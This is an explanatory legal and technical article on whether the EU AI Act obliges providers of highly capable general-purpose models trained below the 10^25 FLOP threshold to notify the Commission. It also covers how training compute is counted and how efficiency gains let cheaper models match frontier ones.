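# Notifying the EU of Highly Capable AI Models Trained Below the 10^25 FLOP Threshold

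## What does the EU AI Act require of the most capable models, and why does it use a compute threshold?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU published it in July 2024 and amended it two years later through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Most of the Act covers AI systems, the finished products and services, and its rules for them depend on how risky their use is. One chapter, which the Council and the Parliament added to the European Commission's 2021 proposal, covers the large models those products are built on. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, explains that the rules for these models depend on how capable the model is.

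Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) ranks with the most advanced ones, and its maker takes on extra duties. The presumption doesn't apply to a model trained with less computation, although such a model may be just as capable.

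### Models, providers and their duties

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into many kinds of product. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples. The definition excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market.

That wording gives developers no number to check. The European Commission supplied one in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The rule has exceptions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets both criteria but is not general-purpose, because it does only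 one narrow task. The Guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies even if the provider offers the model for free or is based outside the EU. For example, a company in California or Hangzhou that offers its model to European customers through an online interface is a provider.

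All providers of general-purpose models must produce some documentation, and providers of models with systemic risk, the legal class for the most capable models, must do much more. The table follows Articles 52 to 55 in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, open-source | Model with systemic risk |
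|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
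| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Adversarial testing means deliberate attempts to make the model do harm or misbehave. The European Commission expects the risk work to continue for as long as the model is in use. The third and fourth columns matter most for a developer who gives a model away. An open-source provider is normally exempt from the documentation and representative requirements if it publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and information on its use. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the provider must not monetise the model. The provider loses all of these exemptions once the model counts as one with systemic risk.

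### How a model enters the class

The Act's rules for the most capable models depend mainly on two definitions. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those at least equal to the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The bar therefore rises whenever the best models improve, and the European Commission agrees that it is not fixed. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that people build on the model.

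The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, gives two ways for a general-purpose AI model to be classified as having systemic risk. Under paragraph 1(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. Under paragraph 1(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). This decision is known as designation.

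Compute first appears in paragraph 2, under which a model "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities under point (a) when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Exceeding the threshold is therefore evidence that a model meets the condition, which is about capability. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in step with the state of the art, and to add benchmarks and indicators where necessary. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are legal acts that adjust details of a law under a power granted by that law.

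Article 52(1), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, sets the notification duty. When a model meets the condition in point (a), its provider must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the condition is met or "it becomes known that it will be met". It is disputed whether this binds a provider whose model stays below 10^25 FLOP. The notification must include the information that shows the requirement is met. For a model over the threshold, the Commission wants the compute estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of how the provider reached it.

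The 2026 amendments did not change Articles 51 and 52. In this part of the Act, Osborne Clarke notes changes only to Article 53(3), on cooperation with the authorities, and Article 54(2), on foreign providers' representatives.

Under Article 52(2), a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can submit arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. For example, it can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the European Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for an exemption because, in its view, a model with good mitigations still poses the risks that those measures address.

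### Counting the compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training, whereas hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, reaching 10^25 would take roughly 1,000 chips a year. Real training runs would need more chips or more time, because their chips operate well below full speed.

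For many language models there is a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words and fragments of words the model is trained on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four.

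Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption would apply. The smallest language model, by compute, among the worked examples in the annex to the European Commission's Guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. That took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

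The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. The European Commission's more general rule covers this case by multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. Unused experts perform no operations, so P has to be the number of active parameters. A hypothetical model might have 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and train on 15 trillion tokens. Its compute would be 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the threshold. Using all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model at more than five times the threshold.

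A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time in seconds, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they actually reached. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the dense model above, estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, could have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

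Lawmakers deliberately used the word "cumulative" for the compute that counts towards the threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes pre-training (the main training run on a very large dataset), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples with a model and keeps the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Tests of the finished model do not count, nor do experiments that informed the engineers but did not contribute to the model itself. Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total in 2024 and developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time is impractical.

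### Why lawmakers chose compute

In recital 111, the Act's drafters described compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and 10^25 FLOP as an initial threshold. They chose compute mostly for convenience. The European Commission likes that it combines model size and the amount of data into a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

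Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out a detailed case for compute thresholds in 2024. They started from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall as it is trained with more compute. Fewer errors tended to mean greater capability, and a more capable model could be more dangerous if someone misused it or it pursued the wrong aims. They also thought a compute threshold would be hard to evade, because a developer who cut compute to stay below it would generally end up with a weaker model.

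Another important reason for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. They have to reserve chips months ahead, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. Providers whose estimate is lower should keep tracking their compute during training and after release.

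The remaining two arguments, that outsiders can check the figure and that it spares small firms, have proved weaker than they sounded. A cloud company can in principle confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the model works, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that in practice the regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves. Small firms were supposed to be spared because they could not afford a training run large enough to reach the threshold, but the price of compute falls over time. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated. In April 2026 the journalist Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months,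 and that the Commission had not committed to moving it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

Heim and Koessler argued that training compute should serve as a first filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige its developer to examine it properly, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. They agreed that risk is tracked better by direct tests of capability and by effective compute, which adjusts the raw count for better training methods. But these were much harder to measure, and a first filter has to be easy to apply early. By that standard, they found the Act's design largely sound. They also suggested pairing compute with capability tests and user numbers, to avoid missing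 the most capable and most widely used models.

### Capable models below the line

If the compute threshold catches a model that turns out to be harmless, the provider can argue this under Article 52(2). A highly capable model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is harder to deal with, because its compute count doesn't flag it. Heim and Koessler anticipated this problem. They wrote that as training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, and any fixed threshold gradually loses its meaning.

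Other routes are more direct. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model that is already trained, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The EU's method of counting covers some of this, since a provider that builds on existing model weights (the trained parameters) generally has to include the compute used to train them. It does not cover the last route, because computation that a model performs while answering users is not training, and the Act sets no threshold for it.

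The European Commission acknowledges that models may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold, and presents designation as the provision for them. But designation is only one of the two ways a model can enter the class. If the dense model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well as the best models on the market, Article 51(2) still creates no presumption about it. Article 51(1)(a), however, depends on capabilities and sets no minimum amount of compute, so on its wording this model meets the condition just as fully as a rival trained with ten times the compute.

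## Must a provider below the threshold notify the Commission?

Under the wording of the AI Act, a provider below the threshold probably must notify the Commission, provided its model matches the most advanced ones. The Commission said in its Guidelines of July 2025 that such a provider does not have to notify, and by early December 2026 it appears to have neither revised them nor adopted a delegated act that would change the answer. Because only the Commission can enforce this chapter of the Act, its view determines what happens to providers in practice, though not what the law means.

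Interpretations differ on what triggers the duty to notify. Under the capability reading, a provider must notify the Commission whenever its model matches the best models, however little compute it used. Under the compute reading, a provider must notify only once its model crosses a numerical threshold, and the only thresholds that exist today measure compute. Under a split reading, a model that matches the best models immediately counts as a model with systemic risk, and its provider takes on the extra safety duties but doesn't have to notify the Commission.

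### The case for a duty based on capability

The European Commission's text of Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)". That condition is having high-impact capabilities, and Article 52 does not mention the compute presumption in Article 51(2). If lawmakers had wanted compute alone to trigger the duty, they could have cited Article 51(2) or repeated the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

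A presumption is only a rule about proof. English law, for example, presumes that a person is dead if nobody has heard from them for seven years. When someone dies in hospital, nobody needs the presumption to prove the death, and the family still has to register it. Similarly, a model below 10^25 FLOP can meet the condition without the presumption. The condition is the same but harder to prove, because anyone who thinks the model matches the best models has to show it.

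The rest of Article 51 mostly supports this. The reference to benchmarks in paragraph 1(a) would serve no purpose if compute were the only test. Paragraph 3, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, empowers the Commission to amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", yet paragraph 1 contains no number. That may be a drafting error, or the drafters may have thought of matching the most advanced models as itself a threshold.

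The purpose of the duty also fits, at least in part. According to the passage of the preamble in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, lawmakers wanted notification so that the AI Office could anticipate these models and start talking to their providers early. They thought this was especially important for planned open-source releases, because safety measures may be harder to put in place after release. A model that is trained with relatively little compute, matches the best commercial models and can be downloaded by anyone is a clear case of that concern, and a rule based on compute alone would miss it.

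Some of the Commission's own material suggests the same. On the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site for people trying to comply, the summary above Article 52 gives two triggers, "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Service Desk answer about the start of enforcement in August 2026, says providers must notify when they know they are developing "one of the most advanced models". Similarly, *GPAI models and risk levels of AI models*, from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, ties the reporting duty to high-impact capabilities and gives the 10^25 figure as an example of when the law assumes them.

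None of these texts deserves much weight. The Service Desk's summaries carry a notice that they are not binding, "the most advanced models" is the Commission's usual shorthand for the whole class, and neither the Commission nor RTR was discussing a model that reached that class with little compute. The summary of Article 52 is the most useful of the texts, because its "or" is hard to explain unless whoever wrote it thought capabilities could trigger the duty on their own.

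### The case for a duty based on compute

The Guidelines describe the trigger differently from Article 52. In paragraph 30, the European Commission tells providers to notify when a model meets, or will meet, "a requirement leading to the presumption" of high-impact capabilities. Footnote 6 lists the possible requirements, of which there are only two without a delegated act: the 10^25 threshold, and a separate compute threshold for a company that modifies a model which already has high-impact capabilities. (The footnote cites Article 52(1) for the 10^25 figure, which must be a slip for Article 51(2).) In footnote 7, the Commission repeats that these are "the only requirements that trigger the obligation to notify".

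In paragraph 31, the Commission asks providers below the threshold only to keep tracking their compute, not to compare their models with rivals'. Paragraph 32, on the contents of a notification, covers compute estimates but has no equivalent list for a provider that wants to report capabilities.

The European Commission answers this most plainly in the Service Desk's list of frequently asked questions, where it writes that providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP "are not expected to notify" it unless it has designated the model. Its separate FAQ on the Guidelines labels Article 51(1)(a) the "compute threshold condition", although the explanation under that label begins with capabilities. *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's web page on how to submit documents, describes providers of the most advanced models as legally obliged to notify, but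 asks for notifications under Articles 51(2) and 52(2), which are the compute presumption and the procedure for contesting it. It doesn't list Article 52(1), which contains the duty to notify.

There is also a legal case for this position, starting with recital 112. Under that recital, a provider should notify within two weeks of learning that its model "will meet the requirements that lead to the presumption", and paragraph 30 uses very similar wording. However, a court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to replace the article's words, and Article 52(1) uses the word "condition". The recital also describes early notice as "especially relevant" to the FLOP threshold, which would be strange if no other trigger were possible. The Commission could answer that lawmakers were leaving room for a delegated act to add other kinds of threshold, such as a benchmark score.

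A better argument for the compute reading is that, without it, the Commission would rarely need its power under Article 51(1)(b) to designate a model for its capabilities, because point (a) would already cover every model that matches the most advanced ones. The compute reading gives each point a distinct role: point (a) covers models above the compute threshold, and point (b) lets the Commission designate individual models below it. Recital 111 supports this division, since lawmakers described designation there as a complement to the main system, for models equivalent to "those captured by the set threshold".

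A supporter of the capability reading can reply that designation would still be useful, because it lets the Commission settle disputes with providers who deny that their models are among the best, and because it covers models that matter for their reach. The designation criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which RTR lists, include a presumption of high market impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This reply is fair, but it makes the word "capabilities" in point (b) seem nearly redundant. The compute reading has a similar problem in point (a), where the reference to benchmarks has no effect until the Commission adopts a delegated act.

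The procedure in Article 52 is also easier to apply to a compute threshold than to a comparison of capabilities. The two-week period can start when "it becomes known" that a model will meet the condition. Providers can easily predict compute because they book their chips in advance. They can only forecast whether a model will match rival models, and competitors may release better ones in the meantime.

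Article 52(2) lets a provider contest the classification "although it meets that requirement", for example by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. This makes sense if "that requirement" means the compute threshold. If it means high-impact capabilities, the provider is claiming that its model both has and lacks them. The capability reading can avoid this contradiction, but it needs the further assumption that the provider is contesting something the law has only presumed.

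### The weak point in the Commission's position

Both footnotes apply "in the absence of a delegated act" on thresholds or benchmarks, and the Commission hasn't adopted one. Article 51(1)(a) contains no such proviso, and its reference to benchmarks isn't limited to those the Commission has approved. In paragraph 28 of the Guidelines, the Commission wrote that delegated acts are to "further" specify the tools for judging capabilities, which suggests that there is already something to apply. In paragraph 33, it refers to models that meet the threshold "or that have high-impact capabilities", which implies that either could trigger the notification procedure.

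If the compute reading is right, part of a condition that the Parliament and the Council enacted stays out of use until the Commission chooses to adopt a delegated act. That could take some time. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but de-prioritised work on systemic-risk criteria.

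Lawyers who advise providers have mostly followed the Commission. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives only two ways for a model to count as posing systemic risk, the compute threshold and designation. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, says the two-week period runs from when a provider meets the FLOP threshold or learns that it has. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* advises providers to estimate compute before a large training run and notify if the estimate reaches the threshold. These client summaries don't discuss a model that matches the best models using less compute. They are good evidence of how practitioners understand the rule, but they don't show that anyone has considered and rejected the capability reading.

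The public consultation probably didn't test this point either. The law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the working paper the Commission put out for comment in spring 2025 did not address notification in detail. The Commission covered it more fully only in the final text, so companies and civil society groups had little to object to during the consultation.

### Could the other duties apply without notification?

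The split reading comes from taking two parts of the Guidelines literally. In paragraph 27, the Commission states that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51(1), one of which is having high-impact capabilities, and that its provider must then comply with the relevant obligations. Combined with footnotes 6 and 7, this means that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best models is in the class, and its provider has all the extra duties but nothing to notify.

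Suppose the provider releases this model on 1 March 2027, knowing from its own tests that it matches the best models available. The Commission finds out over the summer and designates the model on 1 September. The dates on which the duties begin depend heavily on the reading:

| | Capability reading | Compute reading | Split reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the provider notify? | Yes, by 15 March at the latest | No | No |
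| When do the extra safety duties begin? | By 1 March | 1 September | By 1 March |
| Basis for the designation | Article 52(1), after a failure to notify | Article 52(4) | Article 52(4) |
| Possible breaches before September | Failure to notify, and any neglected safety duty | None | Any neglected safety duty |

On the split reading, then, a provider that judged its own model capable enough would have to take on all the extra safety duties and give up any open-source exemptions, even though nobody had told it to.

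That alone is no objection, since laws routinely bind people without notifying them individually and leave them to work out whether they are covered. But the split reading fits badly with the rest of Article 52. Paragraph 6 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, which it can't do for models it has never heard of. Under paragraph 2, a provider presents its arguments against classification "with its notification", so a provider with no reason to notify would have no obvious way to contest its position, short of notifying voluntarily. And because providers report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Office might first learn that a model was in the class after a serious incident had already happened.

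The wording of the Act is an even bigger obstacle, because classification and notification depend on the same condition, in Article 51(1)(a). Nothing in Article 52 allows a model to meet that condition for one purpose but not the other. The split between classification and notification appears only because the Commission used the Act's own test in paragraph 27 and a narrower one in its footnotes.

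The conflict is easier to see in paragraphs 45 and 46 of the Guidelines, where the European Commission distinguishes two kinds of designation. When it designates a model under Article 52(4), using the criteria in Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it. When it designates a model under Article 52(1) because the provider wrongly failed to notify, the duties date back to when the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and the provider may be fined for that failure.

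A provider with no duty to notify can't be at fault for not notifying. On the split reading, the Commission therefore has to use Article 52(4) to designate the provider's model, and the duties begin in September. But under paragraph 27, the same duties began in March. The two dates agree only if a below-threshold model stays outside Article 51(1)(a) until the Commission designates it, which is the compute reading.

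The Commission seems to take this view in practice. According to the Service Desk's FAQ, providers below 10^25 FLOP are not expected to notify the Commission or, unless it has designated the model, to meet the safety and security duties. But "not expected" describes what the Commission wants from providers, which is not quite the same as what the Act requires. The same FAQ answer still lists capabilities that match the most advanced models as the first condition for entering the systemic-risk class.

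The split reading is the least convincing of the three, and a provider can reasonably set it aside. Choosing between the other two is harder, and the two possible mistakes have unequal consequences. If a court adopted the capability reading, the backdating in paragraph 46 would apply to a provider that had relied on the footnotes, and the provider could have been in breach since the day its model matched the most capable models. Whether it could use the Guidelines as a defence is a separate question. A provider that notified unnecessarily would have some paperwork to do, would draw the AI Office's attention, and might receive a designation it would otherwise have avoided.

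### Who can settle the meaning

Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act. Article 96(1) requires the Commission to write guidelines, but they are not binding. If footnotes 6 and 7 of the guidelines conflict with Article 52(1), the article prevails.

A ruling from the Court of Justice could be years away. The question could reach the Court in two ways. A provider might challenge a Commission decision to designate its model or to fine it for failing to notify. Or a national court might need the answer to settle a private dispute, say between a provider and a business customer, and ask the Court of Justice for a ruling. The first route looks unlikely for now. Only the Commission can enforce these rules, and it has told providers below the threshold that it doesn't expect them to notify, so it would have to abandon its published position to fine one for not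 doing so.

EU judges look at a provision's wording, context and purpose. The wording of Article 52(1) quite clearly favours the capability reading. The context is less clear, because the designation power and Article 52(2) both make more sense if the trigger is a number. The purpose gives each side an argument, because the AI Office can't prepare for models it doesn't know about, but a provider needs to be able to tell when the two weeks begin. The capability reading seems more likely to win, mainly because the Commission's alternative requires a court to read "condition" as "presumption". That outcome is far from certain, and a court reviewing a fine might well be more cautious than one answering the question in the abstract.

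The AI Office can also find out about a model without being notified. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a December 2026 article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports that the Office expects providers to have checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. An estimate of training compute is enough for that check on the compute reading, but on the capability reading a provider would also have to know how its model compares with the best ones on the market.

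## How can a model trained with less compute match more expensive ones?

The argument over notification matters only if a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can match the most advanced ones. Developers keep getting more out of the same compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of that, 4.0 × 10^24, for the May 2025 version of its R1 model. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, R1 scored 142 and GPT-4 scored 126. But the best models had also improved by then, and OpenAI's o3, released a month before that version of R1, scored 147.

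### Where the savings come from

Some of the savings come from the architecture, meaning how the parts of a model connect. In a standard language model, each layer adds its output to a running total and passes the total on. Moonshot, another Chinese company, designed a model in which a layer can instead select from the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that in Moonshot's experiments, this design matched the standard one with 20% less training compute.

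Moonshot also changed the optimiser, the rule that sets how far to adjust each parameter after each batch of training data. The usual optimiser, AdamW, scales the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer one, treats a layer's parameters as a grid and evens out the adjustment across it, so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. Moonshot chose a version of Muon for the model in *Kimi K2* (2025) because models trained with it learn more from each token, and added a step that keeps training stable. DeepSeek has since also adopted Muon.

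Better data may matter more than either. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they clean the text heavily, choose the data mixture carefully and generate synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Distillation, the most extreme form of this approach, trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Korean company SK Telecom trained its A.X K2 model on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet the new model scored more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits better data processing, but comparing the two finished models can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of other changes.

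A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so a developer can add experts, and with them room to store what the model learns, without using more compute per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with the company's 2026 model, lists 896 experts, of which each token passes through 16 (plus two that every token shares). The older Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them per token. Training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula 6 × P × D, where P counts only active parameters. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the same text. The dense model would probably have learned more from that text, so the compute saved for equal capability is probably less than thirtyfold.

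Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks that a program or another model can score, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek first trains a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions. Each specialist generates a group of answers to the same question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek then trains a single model to imitate all the specialists.

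Reinforcement learning produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. One estimate collected by Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models as equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, on two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. The compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold, but it adds more capability per operation, at least for problems with checkable answers.

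Computation at answer time doesn't count toward the threshold, and longer reasoning can make up for a good deal of training. DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Pro took almost four times as much. With a larger thinking budget, V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks, though it still does worse on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step work. DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed for long reasoning. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor did.

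Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the EU's threshold may miss the real source of reasoning models' capabilities unless regulators interpret "cumulative compute" quite broadly. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, agreed that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. They still recommended a compute threshold for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, but not for tracking a fixed level of capability.

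### Effective compute

Researchers combine the improvements in training into a single quantity, effective compute. It is the amount of compute that a developer would have needed to reach the same capability with an older baseline method:

E = C × 2^(t/h)

C is the actual training compute, t is the time since the baseline method, and h is the time in which efficiency doubles.

Take a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 21 months after the baseline. For h, use eight months, the figure from a 2024 study described in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Efficiency has doubled 21/8, or 2.625, times, which makes it about 6.2 times as high:

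3.3 × 10^24 × 6.2 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is close to the estimate for GPT-4, which was released 21 months before December 2024. If the eight-month figure was right, a developer could by December 2024 have trained a model as good as GPT-4 with a third of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins. The presumption would not apply to that model, because the AI Act counts C, not E.

The formula leaves out the compute a model uses when answering. For simplicity, it also treats efficiency as a single number that rises steadily and is the same for everyone, which isn't really true.

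### How fast efficiency improves

Doubling every eight months means a gain of 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to three. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from well below that to far above it, partly because researchers measure different things.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues took the falling cost of reaching a given benchmark score with open models, divided out the falling price of hardware, and attributed the rest to efficiency. Members of the same group got a much lower figure in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, where they held the data and model size fixed so that only the algorithms could improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to benchmark scores and training compute, with separate estimates for different model families.

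The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. It identifies the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute and measures how quickly the required compute falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, reviewed most of this literature in February 2026 and offered a best guess that includes post-training.

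The last column applies each rate to the same model as before, with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 21 months of progress.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Error range | Effective compute in the example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | Not given here | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Not given here | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first Llama models | 5× | 2× to 10× (95%) | 5.5 × 10^25 |
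| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | – | 4.2 × 10^26 to 4.3 × 10^27 |

So the same model could have an effective compute just under 10^25 FLOP or more than 400 times that. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and is confident only that efficiency improves severalfold each year. Companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy before anyone can track a long trend, and training models towards the benchmarks makes progress look faster than it is.

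A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the high figures depend on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Without them, the commenter expected the method to give results similar to those of earlier work. This seems a fair criticism of 60× as a general rate. But some models are trained inefficiently, and other developers can match them with far less compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 got about the same index score the following January with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth as much.

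### Some gains appear only at large scale

The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Its main comparison was between the LSTM, a design common before 2017, and a modern Transformer, the design nearly all language models now use. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold.

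Most of that advantage came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other innovations that Gundlach's team tested helped about equally at every scale and together gave less than a tenfold gain. The team concluded that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

That would make it harder to match the leading models from below the threshold, but the evidence is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, and current models are larger still. The team also didn't test better data or post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves open whether efficiency improves faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21 because there is too little data. Ho also points out that models improved over the year to early 2026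 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### Last year's frontier and today's

Suppose one laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and a rival trains one with 5 × 10^25, at the same time and with the same methods. Efficiency multiplies both figures by the same factor, 2^(t/h), so the rival still has ten times the effective compute. The smaller laboratory can reach the level its rival has now, but only later. For a gap of k times, the wait is

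t = h × log2(k)

If efficiency doubles every eight months, a developer needs about 27 months of progress to match a given model with a tenth of the compute (k = 10). At Ho's rate of ten times a year, it needs 12 months. Its rival will also have improved in that time.

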